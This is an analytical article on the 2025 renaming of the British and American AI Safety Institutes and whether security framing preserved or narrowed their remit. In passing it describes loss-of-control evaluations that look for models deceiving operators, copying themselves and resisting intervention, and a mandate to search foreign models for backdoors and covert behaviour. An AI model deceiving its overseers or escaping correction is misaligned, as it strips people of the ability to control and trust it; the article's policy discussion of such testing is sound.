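# Security framing as a way to keep government AI safety work alive under hostile politics

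## The two institutes and the political turn of 2025

Security framing is the practice of presenting work on the dangers of artificial intelligence as protection against threats to the nation, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It became a subject of debate because of two small government bodies, the AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States each announced in November 2023 to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In 2025, after a change of governing party in each country, both governments renamed their institutes. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February and kept the initials AISI. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and by November 2026 it had a third name. Officials in both countries had begun to play down "safety" as a goal and now described the work largely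 in terms of national security.

Some people who follow the institutes think the change kept them alive and preserved their budgets and access to unreleased models, while others think it permanently removed part of their job. Both claims depend on what the institutes were originally meant to do, which their founding documents describe fairly specifically.

### What the institutes were for

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, launched the British institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate models. The UK government's press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described a remit that ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

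The fuller account is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament. Officials there set the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and they named four areas that it would probably evaluate first:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning what a model could do for a malicious user in cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons acquisition or disinformation. This is misuse: harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool.
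- **Societal impacts**, such as biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological effects, manipulation, and damage to trust in institutions. Most of these are domestic harms, which fall on a country's own residents in ordinary use.
- **System safety and security**, or how well a model's safeguards stand up to someone determined to break them.
- **Loss of control**, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Evaluators would look for the relevant abilities, such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene.

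They expected the list to grow. They also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", so ministers did not introduce security as a new concern two years later.

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the American counterpart at the same summit. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and would help carry out the executive order on AI that Biden had signed that week. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) spoke of dangers from misuse and of "risks these systems may not operate as we intend". The latter risks include misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, with no attacker involved.

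The U.S. institute's tasks were more about standards than the British institute's. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) listed standards for safety, security and testing, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could examine emerging risks and "known impacts". Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also included privacy-preserving AI and the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination among the institute's specialities. The strategic vision that the department released for the institute in May 2024 rested on two principles, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that AI safety depends on science.

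### How a government evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. In the simplest kind, evaluators score the model's answers to a set of expert questions. In another, they try to persuade or trick the model into doing things it would normally refuse to do. The British plan for this second kind ranged from automated attacks on a whole system to close examination of a single safeguard. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary in 2025, gave some results of both kinds that February in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that models had first reached PhD-level performance on chemistry and biology question sets in 2024, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that get round safeguards.

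In 2023, the UK government gave two reasons for testing AI models itself, even though developers already tested their own. First, most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Second, it said that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. To tell whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know things that states keep secret. This second reason is a security argument that dates from the institute's founding, and national security testing is also the work that a private testing company would find hardest to copy.

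Officials said that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions about release. They warned that evaluations might miss the upper limits of what a model can do. Under the plan, test results would go to the developer and the government, and the developer would then decide what to do with the model.

Neither institute could require developers to hand over models for testing. The British one was "not a regulator", and its channels for sharing information were voluntary. NIST writes standards that companies are mostly free to ignore. Both institutes therefore relied on voluntary testing agreements, in which a developer lets a government body examine its models, often before release. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI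 Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, each was a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. It would study their capabilities and risks with the company and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British partner. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

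Raimondo had described the original American approach as voluntary measures "coupled with reporting requirements". Under Biden's order, her department was to ask frontier developers to disclose their safety tests and cybersecurity measures. Without the order, the arrangement depends on goodwill. The institute has to stay on good terms with both the companies that own the models and the politicians who fund its staff, because either can end the arrangement without breaking a law. This is a large part of why a seemingly minor change of name worried so many people.

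### Safety and security

"Safety" and "security" overlap in ordinary English, and AI researchers have not distinguished them much more carefully. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating them by intent. They define safety as a system's property of not causing *unintended* harm, and security as its resilience against *intentional* attack.

In their example of a safety failure, a chatbot gives a patient false medical advice because its training data were poor, and the patient relies on it. Nobody has attacked the model or meant any harm. Their example of a security failure involves an adversary, who uses a prompt injection (text crafted to override the chatbot's instructions) to make it write malicious code.

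Many cases fall between accident and attack. Training may accidentally produce a model that treats too much of the text it reads as trustworthy. That flaw may do no damage for months, until someone notices it and uses it to extract private information. An attacker causes the harm, but catching him would leave the flaw in place for the next one. Lin and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a security breach, the hijacking of a self-driving car, ends in a crash.

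Many people use "safety" more broadly than Lin and colleagues would like, to mean freedom from harm of any origin, including both accidents and attacks. The founders of both institutes evidently did, because they put weapons and hacking under an AI *Safety* Institute. In that broad sense, safety includes security, so a body that replaces the word "safety" with "security" has nominally given up the rest of safety, including work on misalignment and bias.

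Another difficulty is that Lin and colleagues mean the security of the AI system (its data, algorithms and operations), while ministers mean the security of the country. If a terrorist asks an intact and obedient model how to culture a pathogen, arguably no one has attacked the system, but national security officials worry about this kind of use. Security in the ministers' sense means protection against anyone who intends harm, whether they attack the model or only use it.

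### The political turn

Biden's executive order on AI was the firmer half of the American arrangement, and it ended first. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). In a fact sheet reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025), the White House called the order "dangerous" and accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control".

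Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. He did not name the AI Safety Institute. The review covered it because the Commerce Department had set it up to serve the revoked order, but national security remained one of the new policy's stated purposes.

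Vice President JD Vance gave the political turn its slogan on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He opened by saying he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The Washington Times (2025) reported his widely quoted line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building, by which he meant power plants and chip factories. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, noted that he warned against "excessive regulation" and that the United States did not join the more than 60 nations, including China, that signed a declaration at the summit.

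In a part of his Paris speech that gets too little attention, Vance also complained that foreign adversaries had "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and promised that "this administration will block such efforts full stop" (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). In a fuller, lightly edited text that lmmx (2025) posted as *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, he promised to guard American AI and chips against theft and misuse, and said near the end that not all safety concerns should be dropped. He was suspicious of large firms that ask for safety regulation, because the rules may protect the firms rather than the public. So he objected to safety as a reason to regulate, and to anything that resembled censorship, but he took threats from hostile states quite seriously. That left some room for anyone whose work on AI risk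 could be presented as defence against those threats.

Some American advocates adopted the security framing within days. In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, published the week after the speech, Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund presented export controls on chips as a safety measure, and Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute spoke of both a "strategic advantage over China" and preventing catastrophe. The article also reported that the Trump administration was preparing to gut the American institute and that the European Union was dropping a plan for rules that would have made it easier for consumers to sue over AI harms.

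Britain's turn had a different motive, or at least a different emphasis, because the Labour government wanted growth. At the start of 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which promised to keep funding the institute, according to Assured (2025). On 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI* that AI was "at the heart of the government's plan to kickstart an era of economic growth". By the middle of the month he was calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress" in a statement to Axios, which reported the institute's coming name change alongside Washington's move away from safety.

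The Americans probably influenced the wording and timing of the British institute's new name more than the decision to change it, though nothing Kyle said in public settles the question. The timing suggests some influence, since Kyle announced the name three days after Vance spoke. Tech Brew adds that Politico had found changes of wording on the institute's website that matched themes in the speech. But the growth agenda was weeks older than the speech, and the government could hardly have thought up a new crime research team, with a partner department attached, in three days.

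### The British text of February 2025

The UK government's announcement of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the renamed institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work on the last group with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

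Of the four areas in the 2023 plan, the first (dual-use capabilities) survived and grew, while societal impacts mostly disappeared. Officials explicitly ruled out bias. They did not mention privacy, persuasion or psychological effects, so it was unclear whether anyone was still supposed to look at them. The mention of freedom of speech is odd because it had not been one of the four areas. Vance had promised three days earlier that his government would never restrict it, and the mention seems to be a response to him.

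Kyle denied that he was cutting anything. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the announcement, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its founding, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle (2025) went further ten days later in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, which said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This may well be true of the staff's daily work, and the founding argument about sensitive knowledge supports it, but it is wrong about the published remit. The previous government had promised to explore "all the risks" and had listed bias first among its examples.

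Other programmes were to deal with bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department addressed it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns adopting AI responsibly across the economy. Neither obviously replaces the tests envisaged in the 2023 plan, in which people with privileged access to the most advanced models would check them for biased outputs.

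The British government kept loss of control in the institute's remit but left it out of the press release. Kyle opened his Munich speech the same day by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated the point more soberly in the statement to Parliament and in the letter to Onwurah, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to say that risks might come from malicious actors and also "from the models themselves".

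The same documents contain many reassurances to business. Kyle said in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, on using AI in public services. Kyle instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He added that Britain would share those results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly, whereas in 2023 the UK government had said that the institute would "make its work available to the world".

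The institute's stated mission is another reason not to read too much into its name. By June 2026 the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and its mission on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page was to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of safety or security.

### The American text of June 2025

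The Trump administration announced the American change on 3 June, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre stayed in NIST and would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers. It would also lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

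The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a tester can show in a laboratory today over those inferred from arguments about future systems, and in 2025 loss of control was mostly inferred. It could still qualify later, because the list begins with "such as" and someone could demonstrate the risk. The British founders had wanted something similar, and their minister hoped to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical". But they had named loss of control and proposed to look for evidence of it, whereas Lutnick neither named it nor instructed the centre to look. He also did not mention discrimination, privacy or the authentication of AI-generated content. There was no American equivalent of Kyle's explicit exclusion or of his letter saying where the discarded work would go.

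Lutnick added foreign competition to the centre's remit. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopted foreign AI, and search adversaries' models for back doors and "other covert, malicious behavior". An earlier, general sentence covers threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but he specified hidden behaviour only for the foreign ones. The centre would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These last two tasks are trade negotiators' work, and the 2023 plans included nothing like them.

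Only Britain literally replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in 2025, though short accounts usually say the United States did too. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither word. The name in a bipartisan bill that had cleared a congressional committee the year before, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, also had neither. Lutnick also did not treat national security as an unquestioned good. He complained that censorship and regulations had been "used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but in the next sentence he said that the centre would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

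On a charitable reading, those sentences are consistent because Lutnick objected to rules that borrow the authority of national security, not to testing for actual weapons risks. He named no rule, so this is a guess. If that reading is right, officials in Washington could use security framing to justify measuring a model, but using it to restrain a developer would be doing what Lutnick had just denounced. Security framing in London did not carry that condition. Lutnick's own case for the centre began with its service to companies as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government", rather than with security.

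## The case that security framing preserved the work

In the third week of February 2025, Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the American institute in a mass firing of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. Fortune (2025) put the coming losses at NIST as high as 500 of roughly 3,400 people and judged the institute "effectively done for". Yet in June it was still inside NIST, with a new name and instructions to keep testing models. Some people credit security framing with its survival.

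### How the argument runs

The political half of the argument predates both new names. Just after Trump's election, Ball (2024), in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, complained that Biden's officials used every policy to advance all their other priorities. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that asks developers to consider systemic bias and to consult environmental groups, among many others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. Legislators in several states had since cited the framework in their bills, sometimes as a minimum standard. Many Republicans decided that AI safety was a progressive cause or a cover for censorship, and some wanted to disband the institute. Ball thought advocates could still win them over to a narrower program, in which the government hired good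 technical people to study the gravest risks alongside the developers. He described this as an opportunity but did not predict that it would happen.

The AI policy newsletter Transformer made the fullest statement of this case in *The AI Security era has begun*, published on the day of the British announcement. The article recalled overwhelming pressure in 2023 to include bias and ethics in AI safety. It argued that combining them had made it harder to act on catastrophic risks, because opponents who disliked one part of a package would vote down all of it. It granted that bias is important but thought nobody could make political progress on it soon. It said Britain had therefore "sensibly decided" to relabel the rest as security, in the hope of making it less polarising. Some commentators thought the government was turning away from catastrophic risk, but the article argued the opposite.

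A critic from the other side read the change in much the same way. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the government to turn the institute into a hub for putting AI to use. Speaking for the Center in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti complained that it was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk instead. She would presumably have objected less if the renaming had quietly ended the risk work.

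Dropping unpopular topics reduces opposition, but an institute also needs allies with money and influence. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration*, which advocates published before Trump took office, noted that Republicans are less inclined to cut defence than civilian agencies and that the Defense Department is much better funded than Commerce. It suggested that Defense could become "a key ally" once there was a credible threat to national security. The UK government later named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners for its institute, and the US Department of Commerce told CAISI to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. If those bodies come to rely on an institute's test results, someone influential will object when a budget official proposes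 closing it.

Security also appeals across party lines. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, tried in 2024 to fund the institute and establish it in law. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he listed hacking that endangers national security and help with biological weapons among the risks most worth guarding against, so an institute that works on both fits his priorities.

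The American institute already had supporters in both parties under its old name, which weakens this case. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) quoted Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, who liked the idea of one agency providing technical services to the whole government. The reason he gave there was efficiency, not national security. Martin Heinrich, his Democratic counterpart on the Senate's AI caucus, saw relative consensus in the Senate that NIST's role was important. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were already asking Congress to make the institute permanent. The security framing may have helped keep some of these supporters, but they backed the institute before it was adopted.

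The companies also matter because testing is voluntary. Under an administration that associates bias testing with censorship, a developer takes a political risk by helping with it. Letting officials check whether a model can help design a pathogen carries very little risk, and the developer learns something it could not easily find out alone. This step of the argument is mostly inference. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a promise in the British press release from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to keep working with the renamed institute "to ensure secure deployment". But he was signing an agreement with the same government that week, and would probably have been polite whatever the institute was called.

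The framing is supposed to protect mostly people, along with the tools they have built and the access they have negotiated. These take a while to assemble. The chronology in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) shows that the American institute, under a president who wanted it to succeed, took a little over a year from its announcement to publish a pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later government that wanted to restart a closed institute would have to do all of this again, and the models would have advanced in the meantime.

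Two former Commerce officials made this point to Axios during the February scare. Jim Secreto, who had been Raimondo's deputy chief of staff, said that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would do best to keep the technical staff and add to it. The other official, whom Axios did not name, thought that being "allergic" to the word safety might not matter in the short term, but that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later. Neither recommended a new label, but both were saying that the staff were worth keeping under almost any policy, and the preservation argument depends on that premise.

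On that measure, the American case did fairly well. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, two people familiar with the centre said it was testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, was still its head of AI safety. The newsletter's overall verdict was less positive: "CAISI isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined."

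### What its supporters thought they were saving

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, argued that the institutes' work mattered more than their names. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying in February 2025, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Carson added that security and safety go hand in hand. When Lutnick renamed the American institute in June, Carson called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, also wrote that the body's primary role looked more or less the same.

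Carson's account is weaker evidence for security framing than it first appears. He credited the work's survival to bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public, and did not suggest that new vocabulary had produced that support. He did welcome the new centre's attention to security vulnerabilities as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security "must go hand in hand". But as a lobbyist who wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, he had good reason to stress continuity and keep any misgivings to himself.

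In March 2025, when the American institute's future was still unclear, the Washington think tank Brookings made the most detailed case for keeping it. Brookings argued partly on commercial grounds that businesses will hesitate to buy AI systems that have not been independently tested, so a company that rushes out an untrustworthy model scares away the customers on whom American leadership depends. It also cited the security firm Enkrypt AI, which had found that R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and weapons-related content. Brookings treated that finding as a public service to companies considering R1. It wanted Congress to establish the institute permanently in law, and said the institute performed a vital function "regardless of its label".

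Even so, Brookings called "safety institute" a misnomer, partly because safety is only one component of trustworthy AI, alongside reliability, privacy and the management of harmful bias. It also disliked the word "safety" because it makes people think of out-of-control AI, a fear Brookings dismissed as "science fantasy". It thought the new British name directed attention to the institute's real work.

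Transformer welcomed the same name because it expected the institute to concentrate on catastrophic and existential risks, while Brookings welcomed it as a move away from existential risk. They can't both have been right about what the word "security" would preserve. They disagree about loss of control, the part of the mandate that many advocates of AI safety care about most. Such an alliance can keep an institute open, but its members will disagree about what the institute should test next.

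### Who chose the framing

Even if renaming the institutes helped them survive, that does not show that anyone renamed them for that purpose. People inside the institutes may have chosen the security framing as a tactic, outside advocates may have urged it on them, or ministers may have imposed it for their own reasons. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

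There is plenty of evidence that advocates urged security framing. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* urged readers to emphasize the common ground between safety and the national interest, and said that clear national security objectives might be the most effective way to get funding. *Making a conservative case for alignment* described months of "actively pitching to Republican lawmakers" in preparation for a possible Trump win. It reported that lawmakers would entertain quite unusual ideas "when properly framed", and were receptive to a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This account comes from alignment advocates who were selling the idea, and it concerns new research funding, not the fate of the institute.

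Advocates have since extended the advice to other countries. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates outside the United States and China to stop trying to steer American developers and to work on their own countries' interests, including resilience to misuse. This would change what they do as well as how they describe it. He also warns that the safety movement has got into trouble before for quick pivots and "perceived two-facedness", a drawback that people who argue security framing preserved the work usually leave out.

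The evidence that ministers made the decisions is equally good. Kyle told Parliament, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," and wrote to Onwurah that he had "instructed" the institute on what to test. The Commerce Department said Lutnick's plans were made "under the direction of President Trump". A British minister could do this without legislation because no law had created the institute, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

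Their motives are less clear. Transformer approved of the British change but wrote that readers should see it primarily as an attempt to "suck up to Trump", and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought Britain was aligning itself with him. If they are right, Kyle was mainly trying to protect relations with Washington, and any benefit to the institute was incidental.

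There is almost no evidence that insiders chose security framing as a tactic. No staff member at either institute seems to have said on the record that they adopted security language as cover. Transformer wrote that Britain had relabelled the work to make it less polarising, but it was inferring the motive and cited no one. The lack of on-record statements doesn't prove much, because a tactic like this works badly once the people using it announce it.

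One piece of American evidence counts against any careful plan to avoid the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported at the end of May, days before Lutnick's announcement, that the administration intended to keep the word in the new name. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The draft later changed, but it suggests that some officials were willing to run a body with "AI safety" in its name four months after Trump took office, so the word was perhaps less dangerous than advocates had feared.

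Whether staff or a minister chose the security framing affects what happens to the work later. Staff who adopt the label to protect other work know what that work is and can bring it back when the politics allow, but if a minister has narrowed their job, they have to wait for a minister who will widen it.

### The view that this was a correction

Ministers and the British institute's leaders deny that the work needed rescuing. They say the institute had always worked on security and that its old name was misleading. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said this in February 2025, and Kyle repeated it to Parliament, adding that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. A government spokesperson told the cybersecurity magazine SC UK that the mandate was now "crystal clear" and where the British public expected it to be. Kyle also appealed to public expectations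 in his letter to Onwurah, but cited no survey.

Some evidence supports this view. Kyle's letter describes close collaboration with defence scientists as continuing rather than new. The American institute's work before it was renamed also fits. According to Brookings, its evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, a month later, OpenAI's o1 both covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The Claude evaluation also covered how well the safeguards worked. Neither evaluation had a section on bias. Hogarth used "security" to cover more than threats from hostile people. Transformer reported him saying that the UK institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems", meaning systems with roughly human-level ability in all areas.

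But Hogarth's claim is too strong as history. Meyer pointed out that the British institute had invited grant applications on societal harms, including the manipulation of public opinion and the reinforcement of bias by AI used in transport or emergency services. Politico, quoted by Transformer, found that the institute had edited its website to remove references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare, and had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience". These edits show that the institute had not always worked only on security. Hogarth's claim is more plausible if he meant that most of its effort went to security.

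Kyle's letter also contains a better argument, though it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing had changed. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly trended upward over the previous 18 months. A government that sees one danger growing faster than the others can reasonably move staff to work on it, whatever they were doing before.

The argument that bias and speech were never proper work for a government laboratory is that somebody has to define bias before anyone can test for it, and a laboratory that does so will end up in a political dispute. People can agree that a model shouldn't help make nerve agents without a theory of fairness. The argument seems right about freedom of speech, where the laboratory would have to take a side to measure nearly anything.

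The argument is less convincing about bias, and NIST itself provides the counterexample. Since 2017 it has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Brookings cited this programme as the model for testing frontier AI. NIST can report that an algorithm makes more mistakes with one group than another and leave others to argue about fairness, and companies have kept submitting their products. So a government laboratory can evidently do at least some work on bias without losing industry's cooperation.

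It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the correction view or the preservation argument is right, because officials would have said what Hogarth and Kyle said whether they sincerely believed the institute had always been about security or were protecting it. The two views differ over how much the institutes gave up. They gave up almost nothing if the renaming only corrected a label, but some of their mandate if it was a rescue. In that case, whether the loss was worthwhile depends on how likely the institutes were to survive without the renaming.

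### An illustrative calculation

A simple expected-value calculation shows what the bargain depends on. The model and all the numbers in it are the author's own illustration, not estimates from any source. Let p be the chance that an institute survives with the security frame, and q the chance that it survives without it. Let s be the share of the mandate that it keeps under the frame, and r the chance that it later regains the rest. Finally, let b be the chance that a later government refounds an abolished institute with its whole mandate. The share of the original mandate that one can expect to have in the end is then:

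- with the frame: p[s + (1 − s)r] + (1 − p)b
- without the frame: q + (1 − q)b

For an institute that survives with the frame, the term in square brackets adds the share of work it kept to the share it can expect to recover. An institute that survives without the frame keeps all its work, so q appears by itself.

| Case | p | q | s | r | b | With the frame | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
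| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Smaller share kept | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Refounding possible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Institute fairly safe anyway | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

In the starting case, security framing comes out well ahead, but it loses its advantage if the share kept falls below about 44%. If the institute keeps only 40%, security framing falls slightly behind, and raising r from 0.2 to about 0.26 would make the two options equal again. Security framing also falls slightly behind with a 30% chance of refounding, because abolition is then less likely to be permanent.

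People are most likely to argue about the value of q. For the American institute, the firings of February 2025 suggest a low value, while bipartisan support and the draft name that kept "Safety" suggest a higher one, so 0.5 is a plausible guess. In Britain, by contrast, the Labour government had promised to keep funding its institute weeks before it changed the name, and nobody was openly threatening to close it. The last row of the table is meant to resemble that situation. Even if the security frame made survival certain, the institute would have to keep seven-eighths of its mandate for the change to be worthwhile. Defenders of the British renaming therefore have to argue either that very little was lost or that the frame brought some benefit other than survival, such as good relations with Washington and American developers.

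The model treats every part of the mandate as equally valuable, so someone who cares mainly about loss of control, or mainly about discrimination, would need to weight the parts and might reach the opposite answer. It doesn't count work that moves elsewhere, as Kyle said the British work on bias had. It also treats survival as all or nothing, although an institute can stay open with hardly any influence, and it assumes that the remaining work is as good as before. Finally, it counts a refounded institute as whole from its first day, which makes abolition look less harmful than it would be, because the experienced staff would have scattered and the tests would be out of date.

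The numbers also depend on one another. Narrowing the mandate further might improve the chance of survival, but it might also leave fewer people inside who remember the work that was cut and want it back, which would lower r.

Perhaps the largest omission in this argument is that officials had more than two options. Brookings defended the American institute as a service to customers, Rounds as an efficient way to provide technical help, and Lutnick mostly as a point of contact for industry. Any of these defenses might have protected the institute as well as the security framing did, and an institute that existed to serve customers would have had no obvious reason to stop measuring bias.

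## The case that security framing narrows or corrupts the work

People who defend the bargain tend to assume that the topics an institute gives up matter no more than the ones it keeps, and that it does the remaining work as well as before. Critics reject one assumption or the other. Some object that both governments dropped domestic harms. Others think people who work on security will neglect accidents and misalignment because they look for an attacker, and these dangers have none. A few argue that appeals to national security lower the standard of safety, which would make even the surviving work worse. A response to one objection may not address another. For instance, moving bias research elsewhere would not reduce the risk of a power grid failing by accident.

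### Domestic harms

The best-known objection to the UK AI Security Institute dropping its focus on bias came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that ministers risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" after promising to tackle them. He said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for this work, though he did not claim that the AI Security Institute was the only proper place for it.

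Birtwistle also argued that after scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, inaction could turn the public against the technology, which ought to worry a government set on growth. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact complained more broadly that a government which ignores the data used to train models leaves decisions about it to the largest internet platforms. Training data had not been one of the institute's four areas in 2023, so Dudfield was objecting more to the government's general direction than to the loss of a particular project.

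Amos Toh made an American version of the objection in November 2026. Toh is a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, where he studies the business of military AI, according to Lawfare. He said in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the administration was presenting decisions about model safety as national security matters that need executive discretion and secrecy, which in his view overshadowed the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His evidence was President Trump's choices for the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that coordinates AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a member.

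The appointments only partly support Toh. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton had called super intelligence a "national security issue" in a television interview. But Trump also appointed Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and told the group to deal with consumers and public interest groups. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, Clayton's formal task includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". The article counts threats to privacy among the concerns Washington should address. The appointments better support Toh's point about who is in charge, since an intelligence chief leads the group and the consumer regulator is one of several members.

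Defenders of the renaming reply that other bodies can cover domestic harms. This is a good answer to some of the concerns of Birtwistle, who spoke of bias in AI "applications". If an employer's hiring software rejects too many women, a regulator with legal power over employers can act, whereas the institute could only have written a report. The answer is weaker for bias already in a model before its release, because a regulator that waits for complaints will usually examine the model only after the public has begun using it.

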